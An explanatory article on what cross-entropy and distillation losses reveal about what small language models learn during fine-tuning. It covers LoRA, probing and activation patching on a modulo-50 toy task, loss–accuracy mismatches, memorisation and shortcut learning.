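# Cross-entropy and distillation losses in fine-tuning small language models: what they show about what a model has learned

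## Fine-tuning, hidden states and three meanings of "learned"

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a large body of general text. It usually has a narrow aim, such as teaching the model a new subject, a new format or a skill like arithmetic. Small language models (roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, such as GPT-2 Small or Llama-3.2-1B) are often used because training them takes relatively little compute. During training, people mostly watch the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from a target. Usually the target is text and the loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. In distillation, the target comes from a teacher, which may be another model or another mode of the same one, and the loss measures how far the student's outputs or internal states are from the teacher's.

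A falling loss shows that the model's outputs are getting closer to the target on the examples used to measure it. People often go further and say that the model "has learned" addition, French grammar, or reasoning in steps. That can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model fits its training examples, that it answers new examples correctly, or that it represents the relevant variable internally and uses it.

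### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. Pretraining sets the weights through a loop that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The model receives the correct text up to some point and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program averages this loss over the sequence. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

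Fine-tuning runs the same training loop on other data. Jurafsky and Martin define it as adapting some or all of a fully pretrained model's parameters to new data in additional training passes. The data might be legal documents, or questions followed by their answers. The loop adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the target tokens. Any change that raises this probability lowers the loss, and nothing in the loop refers to a concept.

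The model trains on the same examples repeatedly, so its loss on them can fall simply because it has memorized them. Trainers therefore also measure loss or accuracy on held-out data, which is not used for gradient updates. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is fitting peculiarities of the training set.

Held-out data can also mislead if people use them twice. A trainer typically saves several checkpoints (copies of the model made during training) and keeps the one that scores best on some held-out set. That score is slightly inflated because it was used to choose the checkpoint. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of fine-tuning methods for classifying unsafe prompts, describes a case where this mattered. Earlier reports that a less resource-intensive method equalled full fine-tuning had used one set both to choose the checkpoint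 and to report the result. With checkpoint selection on a held-out split, one shared training procedure and 10 to 20 random seeds, that method trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The cheap method in that comparison was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it was and trains a correction beside it:

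$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. A square matrix with 2,000 rows has 4 million entries, while at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have only 32,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

How much performance LoRA loses by training fewer parameters depends on the data. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, but fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

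Thinking Machines measured log loss in these supervised experiments rather than sampling answers and scoring them, so it found only that the two methods reached equal loss. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the weight matrices that the two methods produce into their main directions and found very different structure. Different weights can carry out the same computation, so this does not prove that the two kinds of model contain different concepts. But it does make it risky to infer from matching loss curves that the models changed in the same way internally.

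### A task with a known middle step

For most of what one would like to teach a model, nobody can write down exactly what the concept is, which makes it hard to look for. Toy tasks get round this. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, use one that Cabannes and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its two-step version the model receives three whole numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$, each from 1 to 49, and has to output $s_3$:

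$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_2 = s_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Modulo 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the inputs are 7, 9 and 3, then 7 × 9 + 1 is 64, which leaves an intermediate state $s_2$ of 14. The answer is 14 × 3 + 1, or 43. The task is meant to teach the concept $s_2$, and anyone can compute its true value for any input. If the training text contains only the inputs and the answer, the 14 doesn't appear in the data.

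A network can reach the answer without computing 14. Multiplying out the two steps gives $s_3 = x_1x_2x_3 + x_3 + 1$ modulo 50, so a network could compute 9 × 3 = 27, then 27 × 7 = 189, which is 39 modulo 50, and add 3 and 1 to reach 43. When $x_3$ is 25, a network needs to track only whether $s_2$ is even or odd, because the answer is 1 if $s_2$ is even and 26 if it is odd.

Liang and Pan's default model is a three-layer transformer that they trained on the task, far smaller than the models people fine-tune for practical use. It provides a clear example of each claim about learning, but it cannot show how often large pretrained models behave the same way.

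### Hidden states and latent reasoning

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University describes each layer in its course material as adding information to a shared "residual stream" instead of replacing what was there. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. In Liang and Pan's model, a hidden state has 256 entries, and no single entry has to mean anything.

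A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that hidden states encode, often as a direction. For example, hidden states might lie further along some direction in the 256-dimensional space when $s_2$ is 14 than when it has any other value. If each of the fifty possible values has such a direction, $s_2$ is a feature that is easy to read from the hidden states.

Some models write their intermediate steps as text before the answer, such as 7, 14, 43, which is called a chain of thought. A reader can check it, and cross-entropy can train every step because each step is a token with a correct value. In latent reasoning, the model's hidden state at one position becomes its next input directly, without being converted to a token, and this happens several times before the answer. Each vector passed on in this way is a latent token; Liang and Pan's model has six. Coconut and CODI are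 two methods for training such models. Latent tokens have no known correct values to be scored against, and CODI adds a distillation loss that pulls the hidden state just before the answer towards the one the same model computes when it writes its steps out. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of the six vectors represents an intermediate value such as 14.

### Reading and changing hidden states

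A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states without changing the model. Liang and Pan collect hidden states from inputs that the model answers correctly, label each with the true $s_2$, and fit a single matrix that scores each of the fifty values. They then test the probe on new inputs. A uniform guess would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy near 100% means that the hidden state contains $s_2$ in a form that a linear readout can recover, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses it.

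The logit lens needs no training because it reuses the transformer's output layer, which normally converts the last hidden state into probabilities over tokens, and applies it to an earlier hidden state. In an example from the Bau Lab, the model's final prediction after "Miles Davis plays the" is "trumpet", while decoding at earlier layers gives other words, such as "thing" and then "jazz". On the modulo-50 task, one would apply the lens to the latent tokens for inputs 7, 9 and 3 and check how much probability it assigns to the token 14.

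Activation patching tests for cause, by changing a hidden state and watching the output. First comes a clean run on 7, 9, 3, which gives 43. Then the researcher corrupts one input. Liang and Pan double it modulo 50, so 9 becomes 18, $s_2$ becomes 27 and the answer becomes 32. During this corrupted run the researcher overwrites one hidden state with its counterpart from the clean run. If the output returns to 43, that hidden state carried what the model needed to get from the inputs to the answer. Over many examples, the score is the share of lost accuracy that comes back:

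$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{patched accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}$$

A lift of 1 is complete recovery and 0 is none.

### Three claims in one word

In its weakest sense, "the model learned the task" means that the model fits the training examples. Low loss or high accuracy on those examples is enough to show this. Liang and Pan train on 2,500 examples of each sequence length. A model could fit all the three-number examples perfectly by storing 2,500 rows, each with three inputs and an answer. It would output 43 for 7, 9, 3 because it had stored that row.

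Answering new examples correctly is much harder. There are 49³, or 117,649, possible inputs, and a stored table of 2,500 covers about 2% of them and doesn't help with nearly all the rest. The evidence is accuracy on held-out inputs, compared with the accuracy of a simple guess. Always answering 1 is right for about 4% of all inputs, because multiples of 50 come up more often than other products. High held-out accuracy on this task rules out plain storage of the training set, but not the multiplied-out formula, which is correct for every input and never produces $s_2$. Liang and Pan make the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish multi-step computation from shortcuts.

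The distance between the new examples and the old ones also matters. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on group operations, including addition modulo 100, and in some runs removed every example containing a chosen element. None of the networks could then reliably infer that combining the missing element with the identity (adding zero, in the case of addition) leaves it unchanged. The test is harsh because the networks had no chance to train the weights that read in the missing element, but a person who understood zero would pass it.

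The strongest claim is that the model represents the intermediate state and uses it. For inputs 7, 9, 3, this means that some hidden state encodes 14 and that the answer depends on it. Showing this takes both a readout, from a probe or the logit lens, and an intervention. Liang and Pan take two inputs that share $x_3$ but differ in $s_2$, such as 7, 9, 3 and 2, 5, 3, where the second has intermediate state 11 and answer 34. They copy a hidden state from the second run into the first and check whether the output switches, here from 43 to 34. When they copied the hidden state at the first latent token, the output switched to the other input's answer in 80.1% of cases. At the fifth token it switched in only 0.5%, so the answer barely depended on the hidden state there, even though they could still decode $s_2$ from it with probes.

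Even this test is inconclusive, because copying a whole hidden state copies everything in it. A network that carried $x_1$ and $x_2$ forward separately and did all the multiplication at the end would also switch its answer. The readout of $s_2$ makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A network can be highly accurate even when probes find little. Kvinge and colleagues probed their networks for subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one, and report that some networks predicted the group operation with high accuracy while the probes did little better than chance. None of their tests found that the networks treated the identity element differently, and they say it remains unclear whether the networks never learned the concept or the methods were not sensitive enough to detect it. Similarly, if no probe finds 14 in the modulo-50 task, the network may be using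 the multiplied-out formula, or it may represent 14 in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

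## What cross-entropy loss measures, and what its average hides

For a prompt $x$ and a target response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the cross-entropy loss of a model $q$ is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one it gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one it gives probability 1/50 adds ln 50, or about 3.91 nats. Perplexity is $e^L$, the same quantity on another scale, so a loss of 3.91 is a perplexity of 50. A model gets this perplexity if it spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens, including the correct one.

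The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, but whether the model answers correctly can also depend on how it distributes the rest. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.3, which gives a loss of 1.20 nats, and the model outputs its most probable token. The model answers correctly if the other 0.7 is spread thinly across dozens of tokens, but incorrectly if 0.6 of it is on one wrong token.

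### Why the floor is not zero

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context. The expected loss there splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

The entropy depends only on the data, so training doesn't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the data's and positive otherwise. On new text, a model can at best reduce the KL term to zero, which leaves a loss equal to the entropy.

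If each of the three inputs in the modulo-50 task is equally likely to be any of 49 numbers, each has an entropy of ln 49, or 3.89 nats, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach on it. The inputs determine the answer, so the answer's entropy given the inputs is zero. The floor for the four-token sequence is therefore 3 × 3.89 / 4, or 2.92 nats per token. A model that solves the task perfectly still has a perplexity of about 18.5 on this text, even though its loss on the answer token is zero.

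Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary language, but it is above zero because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. A model can get its loss below the entropy on its training examples by memorising them, but this doesn't help on held-out text. Because the entropy is unknown, a model with a held-out loss of 0.8 nats could have almost nothing left to learn about its data or a great deal.

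Comparing two models on the same text avoids the problem, because subtracting their losses cancels the entropy and leaves the difference in KL divergence. The entropy does not cancel when the losses come from different datasets. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from customers of the AI company Baseten. The choice of dataset accounted for 56–87% of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for almost none. The paper therefore compares datasets by improvement over the pretrained model. Different tokenizers also make losses hard to compare, because they split the same text into different numbers of tokens and so change the average. Some researchers divide by the number of bytes instead and report bits per byte.

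### One answer among twenty tokens

The average gives every token equal weight, regardless of its relevance to the skill being taught. In a 20-token response, for example, 19 tokens might be fixed wording and one an answer with 50 possible values. Suppose that before training, the loss is 2.0 nats on each wording token and 3.91 nats, or chance level, on the answer. The mean is then (19 × 2.0 + 3.91) / 20, or about 2.10 nats.

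If fine-tuning teaches the model only the wording, and the loss on those tokens falls to 0.02 nats each, the mean loss becomes (19 × 0.02 + 3.91) / 20, or 0.21 nats. The loss has fallen by about 90% and perplexity has dropped from 8.1 to 1.2, but the model still gets only 2% of answers right. The answer token now accounts for about 91% of the remaining loss. Learning every answer as well would lower the mean loss by a further 0.19 nats, about a tenth of the drop from learning the wording.

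| What the model has learned | Answer token | Mean over the 20-token response | Mean including a 40-token prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.91 | 2.10 | 2.70 | 2% |
| Wording only | 3.91 | 0.21 | 2.07 | 2% |
| Answers only | 0.02 | 1.90 | 2.63 | near 100% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.01 | near 100% |

Someone choosing between these models by mean loss would pick the one that has learned only the wording (0.21) over the one that has learned only the answers (1.90). The example is extreme, since a real model would probably learn some of each. But fixed wording is the easiest part of such data to learn, so learning it probably accounts for much of the early fall in loss on any task with templated responses.

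The second column of means includes the prompt, assumed to be 40 tokens whose loss stays at 3.0 nats each during fine-tuning. Learning the wording now lowers the mean loss by 23% instead of 90%. To avoid this dilution, trainers often mask the prompt, so the model still receives those tokens as input but the training program leaves their terms out of the sum. O'Neill and colleagues count only the assistant's tokens, and they compare each run with its pretrained baseline under the same mask. Even with the prompt masked, the 19 tokens of wording still dilute the loss on the answer token. Researchers have to report that loss separately, which requires no change to training. In this example, it stays at 3.91 nats while the mean falls by 90%.

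A similar pattern appears in real fine-tuning. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes a model trained on people's comments and labels for their stance on a topic. Mean held-out token loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51 after one epoch (one pass through the training data). But the checkpoints scored 19.50% on stance, against 27.78% for the base model, even though the experimenters had selected them by stance score on validation data. Part of the drop came from outputs that reached the length limit without giving a label, and from an "other" label that always counted as wrong on the subset tested. The model may therefore not have become worse at judging stance, but the fall in loss was no evidence that it had improved.

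Reporting answer-token loss requires knowing which tokens carry the answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes specifying these "pivotal" tokens in advance, such as the words that make a sentence ambiguous, and checking whether a difference in perplexity comes from them. Models' benchmark results often didn't match the expected pattern, and in a test on stereotypes, full stops accounted for some of the difference. The method may not apply where nobody can say which tokens are pivotal, as in many of the tasks people fine-tune models for, such as explaining or summarising.

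The longer the text, the more the average dilutes a single error. A wrong token with a loss of 10 nats adds 0.5 to the mean of a 20-token response but 0.001 to that of a 10,000-token document. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model can make confident mistakes on an input while its log-perplexity on that input is arbitrarily close to zero. Common words also dominated the average in *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of perplexity on many kinds of text, while some other words became harder to predict with scale.

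### When held-out loss rises and accuracy improves

Validation loss can also get worse while people's ratings of a model's outputs improve. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded outputs that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that in the first, supervised stage, the models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model (a model trained to predict those preferences). OpenAI chose its final supervised model by reward-model score.

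Loss can rise even as accuracy improves if the model becomes more confident in its remaining errors. Suppose a model answers 100 held-out questions. After one epoch it gets 60 right, giving the correct answer probability 0.7 on each, and 40 wrong, giving the correct answer 0.2. The mean loss is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.61, or 0.86. After four epochs it gets 70 right at probability 0.98 and 30 wrong at probability 0.01, and the loss is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.40. Accuracy has risen by ten percentage points and loss by 63%. Because the loss is logarithmic, it can fall by at most 0.36 nats on a question the model already answers correctly at 0.7, while the loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit.

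This happens even when a model predicts a label rather than a passage of text, so there is no wording to average over. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a small BERT model that classifies Turkish texts by whether they stigmatise stuttering. Mean validation loss was lowest at epoch 4 and rose afterwards, while validation macro-F1, a measure of classification quality, stayed roughly level and peaked at epoch 15.

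Direct measurements of confidence support the explanation. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked the average log-probability of individual outputs through fine-tuning and found that it rose from epoch to epoch for a large share of them, often while their quality fell. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and raised expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%.

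Accuracy on multiple-choice tests can also improve while loss rises. These tests are often scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so the result depends on how likely the correct option is relative to the others. All the options can become less probable while the wrong ones fall the most. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found signs of this in pretraining. After validation loss had started to rise, the gap between the loss on the correct option and the loss on the alternatives kept widening, and accuracy kept improving.

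In free-form tasks, part of the problem is that the loss measures only the probability of one reference text. O'Neill and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss was lowest by about two epochs in every case, and by eight epochs it had risen 40–120% on the harder tasks. However, a judge model's scores for the outputs held steady or improved. A judge can give a high score to any good response, so a model could assign less probability to the reference text without its responses becoming worse.

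During training and validation, the loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but when the model generates a response, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that accuracy on competition mathematics and coding rose over about five epochs of supervised training before levelling off. It suggests that some overfitting may help with long chains of thought, probably because of exposure bias, but the rise in accuracy alone doesn't test this conjecture about the cause.

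### How well loss predicts task performance

Loss can still help in choosing between fine-tuned models. O'Neill and colleagues scored 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that differed in learning rate and batch size. With the base model, dataset and tuning method held fixed, lower loss went with higher judged quality. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from best to worst. The relationship held in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and method, and in the two exceptions the models' losses fell within a narrow range.

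Loss was likely to predict the judges' scores well in this setting, because Baseten had built the training data by revising responses until they passed the same kind of evaluation later used to judge the models. Text close to the reference was therefore likely to score well. The relation between loss and scores was weaker across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the datasets but got lower scores from the judges. Across all nine base models, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35.

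*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, under many combinations of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After post-training, validation perplexity had almost no correlation with accuracy on the paper's reasoning tasks, while the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model correlated with accuracy at 0.62 to 0.84. This is compatible with Baseten's more encouraging result, because Baseten compared runs of a single recipe, each with one pass through the data. *EvoLM* varied the training history much more widely, with up to 32 epochs of fine-tuning in some runs, and so included models trained far past the point where loss stops tracking accuracy.

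A rise in held-out loss also predicts some results that single-attempt accuracy does not. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found the familiar pattern of extra epochs improving scores while held-out loss rose. But the models that scored best after supervised fine-tuning were usually not the best after subsequent reinforcement learning, and the models' held-out loss correlated strongly with their later gains. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured whether any of 100 or more attempts at a coding problem succeeded. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, validation loss was 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after epochs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Epoch 2, which had the lowest loss, was among the best by this measure of success.

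A likely reason is that both outcomes depend on the probability a model gives to answers other than its top one. A model that puts 0.99 on one wrong program will rarely find the right one in 100 tries, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reward. Cross-entropy penalises this misplaced confidence, which single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. In the Baseten experiments, the extra epochs also reduced the ability to follow general instructions. On one dataset, a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of this ability, fell from 0.73 to 0.34 between the second and eighth epochs. Stopping when validation loss was lowest would have avoided most of that fall, even though the loss didn't measure instruction-following.

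Much of the strongest evidence that loss predicts task performance comes from pretraining. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), plotting task performance against validation bits per byte put runs of different sizes and data strategies on a single curve. For one group of tasks, performance was measured as the bits per byte of the correct response, so that part of the result shows one loss predicting another. For the other group, it was measured as mean accuracy over five benchmarks. Such averages are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also notes, especially for small models, whose individual scores fluctuate between checkpoints.

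Small differences in loss are a weak guide to task performance. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight training configurations at 150 million parameters. Every configuration with lower loss than the baseline also had higher average accuracy, but the one with the lowest loss ranked second on accuracy. A gap of 0.05 nats corresponded to a difference of only one or two percentage points. *Small Models, Big Impact* (2025) studied multilingual models adapted to low-resource languages and found that loss correlated moderately with task performance for one model and more weakly for another.

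Some of this spread is explained by how benchmarks score answers. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) compared perplexity and accuracy in compressed models and found a correlation of 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending whose text it gives the highest probability. The correlation was 0.20 on BoolQ, where the answer depends on a single yes-or-no token. The HellaSwag score is computed from the same kind of log-probabilities as the loss, so we should expect the two to move together.

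Loss can also improve across a range of models while accuracy hardly moves. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, cross-entropy fell smoothly with model size while accuracy stayed flat. The relative improvement in loss was about 48 times that in accuracy, but the exact ratio means little because dividing by an accuracy change close to zero inflates it. On arithmetic the same ratio was 0.26, so accuracy improved proportionally more than loss.

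### Training examples that the model never learned

All of these comparisons average over examples as well as tokens. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, checked training examples individually. They fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA2 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters until the training loss converged, then tested each model on the same data. Some of these models are larger than the small models considered here. They also studied OLMo2-7B, whose pretraining data is public.

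To score free-text responses consistently, the researchers turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option and plausible wrong statements as the others. The model answered each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the correct option in fewer than 20% of runs, which with five runs means never. Across ten datasets, 15.3% (± 2.1) of training examples were unlearned.

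The threshold is strict in one way, because a model guessing at random among four options would pick the correct one at least once in five tries about three times out of four. The criterion therefore mostly catches examples where the model consistently prefers a wrong option, and it could miss many where the model has learned nothing and is guessing. But the models were trained to write responses, not to choose between options, so some of the failures may reflect the change of format. A model might still produce the right text when asked the original question.

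A loss curve can suggest that training is finished when the model still makes this many failures. In the 20-token example above, suppose the model had learned the wording and 85% of the answers but was at chance on the other 15%. Those failures would add about 0.03 nats to the mean loss.

Xue and colleagues attribute the unlearned examples to five causes:

| Cause | How they identify it | Share of unlearned examples |
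|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the background knowledge | It fails on the underlying facts even over repeated attempts | 18.7% |
| The training data contradicts what the base model learned in pretraining | It confidently prefers a different answer before fine-tuning | 13.2% |
| The training examples contradict each other | Similar inputs have incompatible answers | 14.1% |
| Later training overwrites earlier examples ("left-side forgetting") | Accuracy depends on the order of the datasets | 17.4% |
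| Too little training on rare or complex patterns | Performance still improves with more epochs | 14.6% |

The shares add up to 78%, so about a fifth of the examples have no listed cause. The researchers tested each cause by treating it. More fine-tuning did little where knowledge was missing. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, going from two epochs to ten raised accuracy by 1.2 points and increased the proportion of these knowledge gaps that the model had filled from 65.3% to 66.8%. Accuracy therefore improved while a third of the gaps remained. Continued pretraining on background documents before fine-tuning brought the proportion filled to 82.1%. This supports missing knowledge as a cause, although the pretraining also gave the model a lot of extra text on the subject.

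Left-side forgetting, where a model does worse on the training data it read first, is the clearest example of an average hiding a change. With the data shuffled and examples repeated from datasets where accuracy was slipping, Qwen-7B's accuracy on a mixed dataset rose from 78.5% to 79.8%. In summarisation, the score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.41 to 0.53 for the first tenth of the training data and went from 0.61 to 0.60 for the last tenth. A single score for the whole dataset would not have shown how much worse the model had been doing on the data it read first.

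The OLMo2 experiments give some idea of how often fine-tuning data requires knowledge that pretraining didn't supply. Xue and colleagues searched the pretraining corpus for material related to 35,000 fine-tuning entries and used a GPT model to compare the two. It found no matching knowledge for 19.3% of entries and a conflict for 14.5%. For professional knowledge, the figures were 27.4% and 18.4%. Since they searched only the most relevant 100,000 passages for each dataset, some of the "missing" knowledge may have been elsewhere in the corpus. After continued pretraining to fill the gaps, OLMo2-7B did worse on all six general benchmarks they tried, by 1.2% to 8.1%. They suggest that the model was still adjusting to conflicting information, but they don't test that explanation.

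## Memorisation, shortcuts and reuse: how the loss falls without a new concept

The loss on the answer tokens can fall almost to zero on every training example without the model learning the concept the trainer had in mind. The model may have memorised each answer, found an easier rule that gives the same answers, or adapted an ability it had before fine-tuning. The training loss can be equally low in all three cases.

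### Memorising the answers

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on randomly labelled pictures, and the networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network's accuracy at predicting random labels as a measure of how much it memorises.

A network can memorise its training examples if it has enough parameters to store the labels. Suppose we replaced the answers to the 2,500 three-number training examples in the modulo-50 task with random numbers from 0 to 49. Each answer takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, to record, so the whole set takes about 14,000 bits. A standard transformer with three layers and 256-entry hidden states has over two million weights, far more than it needs. As long as no input appears with two different answers, the network can produce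 a different hidden state for each input and map it to the assigned answer.

The training loss would approach zero, but the expected held-out loss could not fall below ln 50, or 3.91 nats. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the memorised labels carry no information about new ones, so on average no prediction beats a uniform guess. A confident memorising model can do much worse. If it gave probability 0.98 to one arbitrary answer and split the rest evenly among the others, its held-out loss would average about 7.6 nats.

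Comparing two training runs can also reveal memorisation. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks trained from different starting weights to memorise the same random labels agreed on the training examples but made substantially different predictions on new ones. This check doesn't require correct answers for the new inputs, but models can also disagree for other reasons.

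Memorisation is harder to spot when the data contains a real rule along with some errors. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong answer with every digit changed. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct answer to almost all of the corrupted examples, even though the training data never contained those answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers from the training data instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of these wrong answers, while still answering nearly all of the clean and held-out examples correctly.

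If 5% of the training answers are wrong, a model that can add but has memorised nothing cannot tell which ones, so its average loss on the first digit of the answer cannot go below about 0.30 nats. Any further fall comes from memorising, which teaches the model nothing about addition. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the memorising, because the held-out examples contain no errors and the model still answers them correctly.

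The model also continued to compute the correct answers to corrupted examples whose wrong answers it had memorised. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to these examples one layer before the last, the lens gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

The order in which a model memorises and generalises varies. In some tasks it memorises first and generalises only much later, a pattern called grokking. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied arithmetic with about 80% of the labels corrupted and found that models often memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones very early in training. The models could still recover the underlying rule internally, but fitting the noise suppressed it.

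The closest recent measurements in fine-tuned language models concern memorised text rather than arbitrary labels. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text so that about 5% of the samples were fiction. The fiction was news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries for some models, and fact sheets listing the details of each event for others. On the fact sheets, training loss fell to near zero and validation loss started rising almost at once. The models trained on fact sheets also improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events, even though the sheets stated the facts most directly.

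The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because there were only 100 fact sheets, about two-thirds of them in the training set, and the models saw each one far more often than they saw each article. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events they had left out of training as on questions about events they had included. The scores therefore overstate how many facts the models learned, since some of the improvement came from familiarity with this kind of fiction.

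### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on the training distribution without using the intended concept. It also works on held-out examples from the same source, so held-out loss falls along with training loss and neither curve reveals the shortcut.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data with three different shortcuts. Singh added two to a task where the model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. For the capitalisation shortcut, Singh put negative sentences in upper case and positive ones in lower case. For the speaker-prefix shortcut, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third occurs naturally in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows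 from another. Pairs that share many words are more likely to have the answer "yes", and Singh chose training examples that strengthened this pattern.

The shortcut ratio is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the right answer. Singh trained models at several ratios, mostly between 50% and 99%, and tested each model on data where the shortcut always worked and on data where it gave no help. These are the results at 99%:

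| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut | Drop from accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 51 points |
| Capitalisation | Gemma 3 1B | 60.2% | 39 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | about 70% | 30 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 15 points |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.1% | 15 points |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 82.3% | 11 points |

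Llama scored 93.2% and Gemma 91.8% when trained without the capitalisation shortcut. With two possible answers, a score of 49% is no better than guessing. The shortcut also reduced accuracy at lower ratios. When 90% of the training examples had it, Llama scored 14.4 points lower without it and Gemma 17.4 points lower.

At a ratio of 99%, a model that used only the speaker prefix could be certain of the answer on 99% of examples and guess on the rest, for a mean loss of 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007 nats. Learning sentiment as well could then lower the mean loss by at most 0.007 nats. A model that ignored the prefix and judged sentiment correctly 93% of the time, always with 93% confidence, would have a mean loss of 0.25 nats.

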